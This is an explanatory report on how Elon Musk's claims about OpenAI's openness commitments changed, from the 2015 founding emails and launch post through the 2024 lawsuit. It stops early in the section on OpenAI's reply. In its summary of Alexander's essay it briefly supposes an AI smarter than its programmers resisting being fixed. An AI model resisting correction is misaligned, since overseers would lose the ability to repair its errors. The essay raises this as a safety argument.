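# Elon Musk's Changing Account of OpenAI's Openness Mission

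## What OpenAI promised about openness in 2015

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, co-chaired it and helped fund it. He left in February 2018. In 2024 he sued, accusing the company of abandoning its founding mission, and OpenAI responded by publishing old emails in which he had accepted plans for less openness. The case went to trial in 2026. Judging whether Musk's account of the mission changed has to start with what he and the other founders promised in 2015, in public and to one another.

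Three of those founders matter most to this report. Sam Altman, the other co-chair, ran Y Combinator (YC), a firm that funds and coaches start-ups. Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, had held the same post at the payments company Stripe. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, had been a machine-learning scientist at Google.

Google was also the reason for the project. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly build advanced AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Google owned DeepMind, the laboratory Musk most feared. Digital Today reported from the trial exhibits that when the founders were looking for a name that November, Musk favoured "Freemind", which he described as a deliberate counterweight to DeepMind and to any one company's monopoly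 on digital intelligence.

On the witness stand in April 2026, Musk traced OpenAI's origins to a quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who he says called him a "specieist", according to Fortune (2026). Three months later he told the editor of *The Economist* that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total control of AI, as reported in The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). Musk was recalling these events a decade later, as a litigant, but the 2015 emails support his account of the motive. They are less clear about how OpenAI would counter Google, because "open" can describe most of the ways to break a monopoly.

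### Four things "open" can mean

People on both sides of the dispute have used the word for at least four different things:

- Published research. A laboratory describes its methods and results in papers or posts, whether or not it releases the systems themselves. OpenAI gave an example on an undated version of its mission page, from a time when Musk was still a sponsor: its researchers published at the leading machine-learning conferences.
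- Released code or weights. Weights are the trained numbers that make up a model, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines. Altman proposed such a release to OpenAI's board in October 2022. He wanted to put out a language model about as capable as GPT-3, the company's 2020 system, that would run on consumer hardware. His email appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026), an issue of a newsletter that reprints documents from court files.
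- Wide access to products. The company keeps the code and weights but lets the public use the result. When OpenAI defended itself against Musk in March 2024, it pointed to the free version of its AI, which hundreds of millions of people were using.
- Shared benefits. Everyone gains from AI once it exists, even if the science stays private. Sutskever gave the word this sense in January 2016, in an email to which Musk replied "Yup".

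An AI developer can be open in one way without being open in others. It can offer a model free to hundreds of millions of users without ever releasing the weights, or publish a detailed paper about a model that outsiders aren't allowed to use.

On the same mission page, OpenAI said that it would not keep information private "for private benefit", but that in the long term it expected to set up formal processes for "keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns". Accepting this safety exception does not mean accepting secrecy for profit or for a lead over competitors, and much of the later argument is about this difference.

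### The launch post

Brockman, Sutskever and "the OpenAI team" signed the announcement of 11 December 2015. They began by stating OpenAI's goal of developing AI in whatever way was "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without the need to earn a financial return. This goal covers openness only in the sense of sharing the benefits of the work, not access to the work itself.

Further down, OpenAI wrote that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code". This did not require them to publish, and code was only one of the three options. A researcher could describe a new system in a blog post, keep its code private, and still do what the founders asked.

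The founders were firmer about patents, writing that "our patents (if any) will be shared with the world" rather than that sharing would be "encouraged". But this promise covered only what OpenAI chose to patent, so if it relied on trade secrets instead, the promise would not require it to share anything. The founders also did not say on what terms others could use the patents.

OpenAI also said it would "freely collaborate" with many institutions. It expected to work with companies "to research and deploy new technologies", so commercial partners were part of the plan from the start.

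The founders did not promise in the post to release every system they built, or any trained model, and the phrase "open source" does not appear in it. Readers still understood it as a broader promise. Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, reported in Fortune that evening that OpenAI would make any advances public. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015) described the project as "open-sourcing AI development". The belief that OpenAI had pledged to give everything away therefore dates from its founding, and Musk did not invent it when he fell out with the company.

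The founders said in the post that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and that people should have it as widely as possible, but the sentence exists in two versions, only one of which makes safety a condition. Three sources give the wording "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely": Popular Science's *New 'OpenAI' Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk, Peter Thiel*, published moments after the post; MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI*, published the day after the launch; and Conn (2015), *OpenAI Announced*, which reprinted the whole text for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI. On the current page of OpenAI (2015), the sentence ends "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible".

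Both versions were in circulation within a week of the launch, years before anyone went to court. The Kurzweil Library has the shorter wording on a page dated the day of the launch, and *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) quoted it on 17 December. OpenAI's page has no note about the difference. The edit is small but matters somewhat, because "safely" was the only word in the post that put a safety limit on how widely AI should spread. The sentence now on OpenAI's site expresses a broader aspiration than the one Popular Science's readers saw.

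### What Altman and Musk told Steven Levy

The co-chairs' answers were less guarded than the post when the technology journalist Steven Levy interviewed them both for the launch. Alexander, a blogger who writes often about AI risk, reproduced long passages of the interview, marking which man gave each answer.

Altman told Levy that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone," and he made no exception for dangerous work. Asked whether OpenAI's work might surpass human intelligence, he said he expected it to, and that it would be "open source and useable by everyone" rather than only by Google. He added that people who repurposed the work would not have to share their own versions. Permissive software licences work this way, so he seems to have meant releasing code as well as papers.

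Musk addressed a slightly different question, how many AIs there should be. "We want AI to be widespread," he said. Given a choice between many AIs and a small number, he thought "probably many is good", and that tying AI to individual human will was also good. This is a view about how power should be distributed. Releasing model weights would support that distribution, but so might offering products that everyone can use.

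Levy then asked whether OpenAI would be empowering Dr. Evil if he used its technology. Musk called it an excellent question and "something that we debated quite a bit". Altman answered that most humans are good and together they contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. A single AI vastly more powerful than everything else, he argued, would have nothing to counteract it if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

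In the passages that Alexander reproduced, then, the unconditional pledge is Altman's. Musk neither repeated it nor corrected it.

Alexander thought the answer missed the danger. He worried about a "hard takeoff", a very fast jump from weak AI to AI far beyond human ability. He imagined a careful Dr. Good, who works out the principles of AI and publishes them, but won't build anything powerful until she has tested it. Dr. Amoral downloads her results and turns on a powerful AI without testing it. Alexander argued that open release lets the most careless person in the world set the pace, and that it hardly matters who was meant to "use" the AI if nobody can control it. He granted that OpenAI's plan made sense if AI improved slowly and stayed manageable. He hoped that its leaders had "a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly". Altman had proposed such a process to Musk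 four weeks earlier.

### What the founders planned in private

The emails of 2015 show that selective release was part of the plan before OpenAI had a name. On 24 June Altman sent Musk an outline, which is also in *OpenAI Email Archives*. It aimed to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology. Five people would govern it, and Altman suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The five would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when that was not obvious. Altman proposed "an ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source and which to keep back.

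Musk answered that night: "Agree on all."

Those three words are limited evidence of what Musk thought about open-sourcing. Altman's email also covered team size, office space, researchers' pay and a public letter on regulation, and nothing shows that Musk gave the line on open-sourcing any particular thought. Still, he agreed to it without reservation. Altman did not specify in that line the grounds for withholding work. He mentioned safety elsewhere in the email, but did not say that danger would be the only reason to keep something back.

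By 20 November Altman had a more specific plan for a Delaware nonprofit, with himself, Musk and Sutskever on the board and two outsiders to be added later. The bylaws would require the board to approve the release of any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. Altman asked Musk whether the plan worked for him "at a high level". The rule was a safety exception in the strict sense, with a named body to apply it, and Musk would have had a vote.

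Musk's reply did not address the clause. He wanted the laboratory to be independent of YC, disliked the mix of YC stock and nonprofit salaries, and thought an ordinary corporation with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. OpenAI (2024) published the exchange to show that he had questioned the nonprofit form. The exchange also shows that he knew of a plan to restrict dangerous releases and did not object, but it does not show that he endorsed the plan.

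Musk was more involved in the public language. On 23 November Brockman sent him three possible names, Axon, AI Summer and Difference Engine, none of which referred to openness. Musk was still considering "Freemind", which to him suggested "maximum freedom of action for humanity", but he was also willing to accept "Cogito". On 3 December he wrote that they could call it the "Open AI Institute", according to Internal Tech Emails.

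Five days later he sent Altman his own draft of the announcement's opening. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent," he wrote, and he wanted the first paragraphs right because the press would quote them. He described the company's "underlying philosophy" as to "disseminate AI technology as broadly as possible", so that the power of digital intelligence would not become "overly concentrated". Altman replied about an hour later with a revision that kept both ideas. Neither draft has a safety qualifier, so the "safely" that Popular Science quoted must have been added in the last three days.

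In their drafts, both men also wrote that OpenAI would disseminate AI technology. In the published post, the founders said only that they could "better focus on a positive human impact" and that they believed AI "should be" broadly distributed. Of the three versions, Musk's comes closest to the open mission that he later accused OpenAI of betraying. He described it as recruitment copy, and he wrote it less than three weeks after reading Altman's plan for board consent.

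OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware that same day, 8 December. The text is attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which it submitted to California's attorney general while Musk was still listed as a director. Under Article Third, OpenAI's purpose is to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The article also provides that the public is to benefit from the results and that OpenAI "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

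The certificate that defined the nonprofit's purpose does include the words "open source". But "will seek" commits the corporation only to an effort, and the certificate does not define "applicable", name anyone to judge it, or mention safety as the test. A board could have read the clause as permission to withhold a system that was dangerous, expensive, or attractive for a competitor to copy. The firmer language in the certificate, which OpenAI later changed, concerns money. The corporation was "not organized for the private gain of any person", and Article Fifth irrevocably dedicated its property to the purposes in Article Third, which included the qualified open-source clause.

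## Emails of 2016–2018 in which Musk accepted less openness

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Musk received an email objecting to its openness from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind and the rival he most feared. Hassabis mentioned interviews in which Musk, Altman and others at OpenAI had been "extolling the virtues of open sourcing AI". He wrote that open sourcing was no panacea for the safety problem and that there were good arguments that it was "actually very dangerous". He linked to Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* for the more obvious ones and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

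Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman six minutes after it arrived. Sutskever answered at 9:06 Pacific time, and Musk replied "Yup" at 9:11.

OpenAI (2024) published the last two messages on 5 March 2024, days after Musk sued. The thread also came out among the court documents, but the copy in *OpenAI Email Archives* redacts the name of the man who wrote to Musk. Internal Tech Emails (2026) has since published a version from the trial record that names Hassabis, and the website Digitpatrox also identified him in its account of the trial. The name matters a little because Musk had obvious reasons to dismiss advice from DeepMind, yet he agreed with a reply that conceded much of it.

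### The argument in Alexander's essay

Alexander opened with a parable set in the 1920s. Rich, well-meaning people fear that one country will corner the world's uranium and monopolise the atomic bomb. They pay physicists to design a bomb that anyone can build from car parts, and they send the instructions to every household. But unless the builder gets it exactly right, the bomb explodes on the workbench and destroys a hemisphere. The plan prevents a monopoly, but both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

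Alexander's case against open AI starts from a race between the careful Dr. Good and the careless Dr. Amoral. Dr. Amoral skips the years of testing, so safety depends on Dr. Good having a lead. Alexander had hoped she would get one because the best researchers would understand the stakes and join her, but she loses that lead if she publishes her findings.

How much this matters depends on how fast AI improves once it starts to work. Alexander expected a hard takeoff, mostly by analogy with biology. He wrote that evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only some tens of thousands to get from spears to nuclear weapons. He inferred that the step from a dim animal to a human is small in engineering terms. Once programmers had the principles for an AI as clever as a cow, they might reach human level and then pass it mostly by adding simulated neurons.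 Giving everyone an AI of their own would then be pointless, because people would have hardly any time in charge of their AIs.

Alexander also raised the control problem, the difficulty of getting a powerful AI to do what its makers meant. He pointed out that Google Maps still occasionally suggested driving off a cliff, even though Google's engineers had worked on it for years and tens of millions of people had used it. Google can fix such errors, but an AI smarter than its programmers might resist being fixed, and its good behaviour when it was only as intelligent as a cow would be weak evidence of how it would behave later. Developers would therefore have to test slowly and start early, and open release would take away the time to do so.

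Alexander then asked what benefit openness would bring. If AI improved slowly, he didn't think a monopoly would be much worse than Microsoft's old grip on personal computing, which Apple and Google broke. Governments could also regulate a company that grew too strong. A company could overpower a government only in a fast takeoff, when its AI improved too quickly for anyone to respond, and that is when publishing is most dangerous. This puts OpenAI's two fears in conflict, because openness would make things worse in the one case where a monopoly would be catastrophic. Alexander even wrote that he would take Google ruling the world, which Musk had helped found OpenAI to prevent, over human extinction.

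All of this depends on how fast AI improves, as Alexander granted. A reader who expected gradual progress could accept that the race and the control problem were real and still want OpenAI to publish. The evidence for a fast takeoff was an analogy with evolution, which is a weak basis for predicting how software will improve.

### What Sutskever wrote and what Musk agreed to

Sutskever began by restating the argument of Alexander's essay that if there is a hard takeoff, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything makes it easy for "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware" to build unsafe AI. Alexander had worried about the most careless person in the world, but Sutskever put more emphasis on hardware, which narrows the danger to people with access to very large amounts of it. He then made three distinct claims.

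One was about timing. As OpenAI got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". His reasoning up to then had depended on two conditions, but he attached none to this conclusion. He also didn't say how close OpenAI would have to be, or who would decide. He probably wasn't thinking of the distant future, though. In a July 2017 email he told Musk that in as little as four years each overnight experiment might use enough computing power to produce AGI, given the right algorithm. He thought finding that algorithm would take another two to four years.

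Sutskever also wrote that the "Open" in the name means that "everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI after its built", and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He defined openness as shared benefits and attached no safety condition. On a literal reading, OpenAI could keep its science private for any reason and still be open, provided that everyone benefited in the end.

Sutskever added in brackets that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" in the short term and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". So he was not proposing to close anything in 2016, but his stated reason for openness was that it helped with hiring, and he expected that reason to stop applying. Musk had described his own draft of the launch announcement in much the same way a month earlier.

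In the main text of its March 2024 post, OpenAI quoted only the middle of this email, leaving out the reasoning about hard takeoff before it and the parenthetical about recruitment after it. The omissions make the email seem to justify secrecy more broadly than it did.

Musk's "Yup" shows at least that he agreed with a plain statement that OpenAI's name did not oblige it to share its science. That is hard to reconcile with a belief, in January 2016, that OpenAI had promised to publish everything for good. Fortune (2024) went too far in reporting that Musk had "signed off on" the idea that OpenAI wouldn't build open-source AGI, because Sutskever had written that withholding the science would be acceptable, not that OpenAI had decided to withhold it. Knight (2024), in his newsletter for Wired, concluded more carefully that Musk "was not dogmatic" about giving everything away, though he also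 thought the reply seemed to contradict the lawsuit.

Musk's one-word reply doesn't make clear which of the three claims he was agreeing to. He had just passed on a warning about safety, so he most likely accepted the safety argument and took the sentence about science as part of it. Or he may have agreed with the whole email without separating its parts. Nothing in the thread suggests that he was thinking about secrecy for profit, and he wrote nothing about who should decide when to stop sharing. He also spent no more than five minutes on the reply. Even so, OpenAI's lawyer questioned him about the email on the witness stand in 2026, according to Techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

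Musk, however, readily objected to things he disliked. In September 2016 Altman sent him draft terms under which Microsoft would sell OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million, and OpenAI would "evangelize" Microsoft's products. Musk replied within 33 minutes that it made him "feel nauseous", and he pasted in the clause he objected to. If Musk had thought Sutskever's definition of "open" betrayed the project, he would probably have told Sutskever.

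### An answer for Wired

Musk had more time to think about the next request. Brockman had given Wired an interview, and the magazine's fact checker wanted to know whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. At 12:53 a.m. on 21 March 2016, Brockman sent Musk a proposed answer and asked whether it matched what he would say.

Brockman wrote that OpenAI believed giving away its research was best in the short term, but that this could change later on. If a technology might be dangerous, for instance, OpenAI could do better "not to immediately share" it. He wrote that OpenAI would in all cases give away the benefits of its research, and wanted them to go to the world rather than a single institution.

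Musk replied six hours later: "Sounds good."

This is better evidence than "Yup", because Brockman had explicitly addressed whether OpenAI gave everything away and had asked for Musk's view of the answer. He had also written the answer for a magazine, so Musk was approving a public position. Brockman's example was a mild safety exception, since "not to immediately share" could mean only a delay. But it illustrated a broader rule, that OpenAI would do whatever most benefited the world at any given time, which could justify many decisions.

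The fact checker had also asked whether OpenAI believed that putting the most sophisticated AI into as many hands as possible was humanity's best protection. Brockman repeated the idea that many agents of similar ability could keep a bad actor in check, but he sounded less sure than Altman had in December, adding that he "wouldn't claim we have all the answers". Musk approved this answer too. Both messages had become public in court documents by mid-November 2024.

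Musk described the mission in his own words five weeks later, when the New York Times asked him to respond to Mark Zuckerberg, who had called fears about AI "hysterical". Musk wrote to his aide Sam Teller that it was wise to approach AI with caution and ensure that its power was "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person", adding, "That is why we created OpenAI." He did not mention papers or code. He feared DeepMind as much as ever. In February he had told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

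### The mission page and the talks of 2017

The mission page on which OpenAI ruled out secrecy "for private benefit" but expected to need it for safety is undated. It most likely comes from the second half of 2017, because it lists 60 full-time staff, and Sutskever counted 55 people in July 2017 and was aiming for 80 by January.

The list of what OpenAI gave away includes only conference papers, blog posts, and open-source "software tools for accelerating AI research", which are much less than the AI itself. The page names Musk among the sponsors, but that doesn't show that he read the wording. Of all the statements from these years, this page comes closest to the distinction he would later need, because it allows secrecy for safety but not for gain.

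On 21 July 2017, Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and wrote that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". He added that this was perhaps one more reason to "change course". OpenAI published the exchange in December 2024 as part of its case that Musk had wanted a for-profit company, and "change course" probably referred to the company's structure. Brockman took it that way and answered with a plan for a nonprofit until the end of 2017, then a for-profit, then at some point a government project. But the worry makes little sense for a laboratory that means to publish everything, since China could get its work by reading the papers. Musk did not go on to propose secrecy in the messages that OpenAI released.

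The talks about a for-profit failed that September. Musk had asked for majority equity, initial control and the chief executive role, and Sutskever and Brockman had objected that he could end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". In the messages made public so far, the founders argued about shares, board seats and Musk's time, but nobody asked whether a for-profit OpenAI would keep publishing. *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) reports that Musk left in February 2018, citing a conflict with his role at Tesla. OpenAI says he also believed it had no chance of success and planned to build a competitor inside Tesla.

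### Karpathy's warning about helping Google

Just before he left OpenAI, Musk endorsed an argument against open research from Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher then working on AI at Tesla. The argument had nothing to do with safety. On 31 January 2018, Karpathy sent Musk a count of papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. Google had 83, and the top American universities had 20 to 30 each. Musk forwarded the count to OpenAI's leaders, commenting that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google".

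Brockman defended OpenAI's record that night and explained that a count of papers was a poor measure of it because, he wrote, "We don't encourage paper writing". In the launch post two years earlier, he and his colleagues had written that researchers would be strongly encouraged to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code. OpenAI could still publish through posts and code, and Brockman told Musk that it should lead by example and keep other developers "honest and open". Even so, Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had told Musk in writing that the most traditional form of open research was not a priority, and Musk's next message to him was about Tesla.

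Musk had meanwhile asked Karpathy what made sense. Karpathy replied just before midnight that OpenAI was spending cash quickly and could not raise enough to compete. He put DeepMind's running costs at perhaps half a billion dollars a year, a small sum for a parent company with a net income of about $20 billion. He also suspected that computing power was necessary to reach AGI and possibly sufficient. He thought new algorithms mattered less, because anyone could use a published advance almost at once, and those with the most computers would gain the most from it. If OpenAI couldn't seriously compete but continued to do its research in the open, he wrote, it might be "making things worse" and helping Google "for free".

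Sutskever had feared in 2016 that open science would help someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware. By July 2017 he was estimating that Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, had around 100,000 graphics chips, against 600 at OpenAI. The safety and competitive arguments were therefore both largely about a rich developer using OpenAI's published work, though the reasons for concern were quite different. This is one reason the two are hard to distinguish in practice, since a laboratory that stops publishing can nearly always give safety as the reason.

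Karpathy considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company, but thought building a product would take too long and distract from research. He believed the most promising option was for OpenAI to attach itself to Tesla and use it as a "cash cow".

At 3:52 the next morning, 1 February, Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman. "Andrej is exactly right," he wrote. He said Tesla was the only path that "could even hope to hold a candle to Google", and that even then the chance of being a counterweight was small.

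It is uncertain how much of Karpathy's email Musk meant to endorse. Taken literally, "exactly right" covers all of it, including the passage on open research. But everything Musk added was about Tesla and money, and Karpathy warned only that open research would backfire if OpenAI could not compete. Someone who thought Tesla's money would let OpenAI compete could agree with the whole email and still want OpenAI to publish its research. Musk's endorsement is therefore weak evidence that he wanted less openness. It does show that he had read an argument for less openness based purely on competition and raised no objection on principle. He was also proposing to put OpenAI inside Tesla, a listed company, although Sutskever and Brockman had warned him in September that Tesla's duty to its shareholders did not fit OpenAI's mission.

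OpenAI quoted Musk's comment in its post of March 2024 without naming Karpathy, whose name came out later with the court documents.

### The draft Charter

Musk last agreed to less openness after he had stepped back from OpenAI. On 25 March 2018 Shivon Zilis, a go-between for him and OpenAI, reminded him that he was "still technically on the board" and should send Altman a note resigning effective 20 February. On 2 April Altman sent him the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles due to be published the following week, and asked for his thoughts.

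Under the last heading, OpenAI wrote that it currently published most of its AI research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. Musk replied 51 minutes later, "Sounds fine." Like the exchange about Wired, this one became public through the 2024 court documents.

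Brockman had told Wired that sharing might not always be best, but in the draft Charter OpenAI said it expected to publish less. The draft also put "security" beside safety, without defining either, and left out the mission page's promise about private benefit. It commits OpenAI to minimising conflicts of interest and avoiding uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", but does not forbid secrecy for commercial reasons. Musk was leaving the board and had little stake in the wording, so his two-word reply is weak evidence of what he believed. It does show that he knew before the public did that OpenAI intended to become less open, and that he was content with the reasons it gave.

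On 26 December 2018, Musk wrote to OpenAI's leaders that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, their chance of being relevant to Google was "0%. Not 1%." He told them they needed billions of dollars a year immediately, "or forget it". In the published parts of that email, which OpenAI released, he did not complain that OpenAI was sharing too little.

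## Musk's public attacks on a closed OpenAI, and OpenAI's reply, 2019–2024

Musk publicly stayed on good terms with OpenAI for a while after he left. In August 2018, he congratulated the company when its software beat human players at a video game, according to Inverse.

The following February OpenAI demonstrated GPT-2, a program that could write authentic-looking fake news from a few pieces of information. It applied the safety exception and withheld the most sophisticated versions because people might misuse them. Within days Musk tweeted that he had left over disagreements about OpenAI's development and had not "been involved closely" for more than a year, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk Left OpenAI to Focus on Tesla, SpaceX* (2019). He was distancing himself from the company, but in the remarks Bloomberg quoted he did not object to its withholding those versions.

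### Criticism before ChatGPT

Musk was criticising OpenAI's secrecy by February 2020, four years before he sued. The journalist Karen Hao had just written in MIT Technology Review that competitiveness and pressure to raise money had eroded OpenAI's founding ideals of "transparency, openness, and collaboration". Musk tweeted in response that "OpenAI should be more open imo", and that every organisation developing advanced AI should be regulated, "including Tesla", as The Irish Times reported. Inverse called this a change of tone.

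He did not mention source code. Hao had described OpenAI as secretive, and Musk was asking for regulation at the same time, so by "more open" he may have meant that outsiders should be able to see what OpenAI was doing. He also tweeted that he had "no control & only very limited insight into OpenAI" and that his confidence in its safety was "not high", according to Fortune (2022). In January 2016 he had accepted that safety might be a reason for less openness, but now he seemed to treat secrecy as a safety problem in itself.

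The next complaint was about a commercial deal. OpenAI had not released the weights of GPT-3, its 2020 language model. It sold access through an API, which let developers' software send requests to the model on OpenAI's computers, and tens of thousands of people had applied to use it. On 22 September OpenAI (2020) announced that it had also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's products. Other customers could still buy access, but only Microsoft got the source code and the right to modify it, as the Polish technology site CentrumXP (2020) explained.

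Two days later Musk tweeted, "This does seem like the opposite of open," and added that Microsoft had "essentially captured" OpenAI (CNN, 2020). According to CentrumXP, he was replying to someone who had suggested the name "ClosedAI". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made the same joke that week and called OpenAI a for-profit company "for all intents and purposes", as quoted in Slashdot's *Elon Musk, Others, Criticize Microsoft's Exclusive License for OpenAI's GPT-3*. It is unclear when Musk first used the name himself, but other people used it years before he made it famous.

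### Open source as the reason for the name

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a month after Musk bought Twitter. Musk called the chatbot "scary good". He then wrote that he had just learned OpenAI was using Twitter's database for training, that he had paused its access, and that he wanted to know more about its governance and revenue plans. Fortune reported that he added, "OpenAI was started as open-source & non-profit," and said neither was still true. This was an unqualified claim about what OpenAI's founders had set up, whereas in 2020 he had said how the company ought to behave.

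Musk made the claim more specific on 17 February 2023. According to Business Insider, a Twitter user had asked why he co-founded OpenAI if he thought AI was among the biggest risks to civilisation. Musk replied that OpenAI was created as an open-source nonprofit to counterbalance Google, and that open source "is why I named it 'Open' AI". He wrote that it had since become a "closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft". Fortune (2023) took this as Musk disowning one of his most famous creations.

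Of Musk's claims, his explanation of the name fits the emails worst. He may have had open source in mind when he proposed the name in December 2015, but a month later he accepted without comment Sutskever's definition of "open" as shared benefits.

OpenAI gave Musk a better example in March 2023, when it released GPT-4 with a 98-page technical report that withheld details of the model's architecture, hardware, training data and training method. The report cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Fortune (2023) quoted the passage and some of the reaction. Ben Schmidt, an executive at the mapping company Nomic AI, thought it settled that OpenAI was not open. Walid Magdy, a fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, didn't mind the secrecy but thought OpenAI should at least rename itself ClosedAI.

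OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for a time because of concerns about misuse. It later kept GPT-3's weights private while selling access to the model. It then disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's design, giving two reasons and listing competition first.

That week, though, Musk was complaining about money. He asked how a nonprofit to which he had given about $100 million had become a for-profit company worth $30 billion (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk fumes over OpenAI becoming ‘$30B market cap for-profit’*). In May he put his donations at around $50 million, and in his lawsuit he put them at more than $44 million.

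His interviews that year combined the two grievances. In April he told the television host Tucker Carlson that he had taken his "eye off the ball" and that OpenAI was now closed source and "obviously for profit", according to TheWrap. On 16 May he told CNBC, "The name OpenAI refers to open source." He had reasoned that the opposite of Google, which was closed source and for profit, would be an open-source nonprofit. He compared OpenAI to a charity for saving the Amazon rainforest that became a lumber company and cut down the trees. When the interviewer, David Faber, asked whether he had taken any action, such as suing, Musk said the change "doesn't seem legal". He did not mention that the founders had planned to withhold dangerous work.

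Musk came closest to qualifying his position in November 2023. When the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him about the pros and cons of open-sourcing AI, he said he was "generally in favor", perhaps after a delay of about six months, which he did not explain. Later in the conversation (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*), he wondered what open-sourcing a model even meant. He said that the code is short, the trained model is a giant file of numbers, and most of the work goes into separating good data from bad. So he knew that a company can release a model's weights and still keep the most valuable part of its work private. He still repeated that the "open" in OpenAI was "supposed to mean open source", and he called the company's present form "not good karma".

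Altman rejected the whole description. "We open-source a lot and will continue to do so in the future," he said, as quoted in Storyboard18's *Not controlled by Microsoft, said OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2023). He also denied that OpenAI was seeking maximum profit or that Microsoft controlled it.

### The complaint of February 2024

On 29 February 2024 Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in the Superior Court in San Francisco. Musk's *Complaint* (2024) accused them of breaking a "Founding Agreement" that the three men had made in 2015. He alleged that under this agreement OpenAI would be a nonprofit developing AGI for humanity's benefit and "would be open-source, balancing only countervailing safety considerations", which ruled out secrecy "for proprietary commercial reasons".

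Musk had left this exception out of his tweets and his CNBC interview. It made his claim more consistent with the written record, since Altman's plan for board approval of dangerous releases and the 2017 mission page both allowed secrecy for safety. But it also meant that Musk could not win this part of the case just by showing that GPT-4 was closed, because OpenAI would have kept the agreement as he described it if it had closed GPT-4 for safety.

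Musk alleged in his complaint that the secrecy around GPT-4 was "primarily driven by commercial considerations, not safety". He made the allegation "on information and belief", meaning that he believed it but did not know it at first hand. He argued that Microsoft stood to make a fortune selling GPT-4 and could not do so if OpenAI gave the technology away. He did not quote the GPT-4 report, which cited both competition and safety in the same sentence as reasons for the secrecy. OpenAI's admission about competition would have been stronger evidence of a commercial motive than anything in the complaint.

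Because OpenAI had two motives, whether it breached the alleged agreement depends largely on how strictly one reads the terms. "Only" suggests that OpenAI could give no weight to competition, in which case it came close to conceding a breach in the GPT-4 report. To apply "primarily," a court would probably have had to compare the two motives, and it would have needed internal evidence to do so.

Another of Musk's claims made the safety exception harder to dismiss. OpenAI's licence to Microsoft excluded AGI, so he asked the court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI and that Microsoft had no right to it. Yet he had begun the complaint by calling AGI perhaps the greatest existential threat humanity faces. If a judge took both statements seriously, OpenAI's reasons for keeping GPT-4's design secret would look stronger. OpenAI was already selling access to the model to anyone who paid, which Musk could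 fairly have used to question its motives. But a company can cut off a customer who misuses its model, while it can't take back weights or a method it has published.

In the lawsuit, Musk was also more forgiving of the earlier models than he had been on Twitter. He alleged that OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2 "as contemplated by the Founding Agreement", without mentioning that it had first held the model back. He accepted GPT-3 because OpenAI had published a detailed paper from which others could build similar models, although in 2020 he had called Microsoft's licence for it the opposite of open. He dated the breach to 2023. His case relied on a clear change from open to closed, which GPT-3 complicates because OpenAI had published the research but kept the weights and sold access.

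Musk alleged a breach over GPT-4 that had more to do with published research and access than with open-source software. He said OpenAI had not disclosed the model's "architecture, hardware, training method, and training computation", and had put up a "paywall" by charging for use. Among other remedies, he asked for an order requiring OpenAI to continue its "long-standing practice" of making its research and technology available to the public.

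There was no signed contract, so Musk's lawyers relied on emails and the certificate of incorporation, which promised to open-source technology "when applicable". They quoted the June 2015 proposal to which Musk had replied "Agree on all", but in the body of the complaint they left out Altman's line about deciding which work to open-source and which to keep back. They also quoted the April 2018 draft Charter's promises about broad benefit and conflicts of interest, but omitted its forecast that OpenAI would publish less, and Musk's reply that it sounded fine.

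### OpenAI's reply and the offer to rename

The next day, OpenAI's leaders told staff that the company "categorically disagrees" with the suit and suggested that Musk might be acting out of regret (Metz, 2024, *OpenAI ‘categorically disagrees’ with Elon Musk’s lawsuit against it*).

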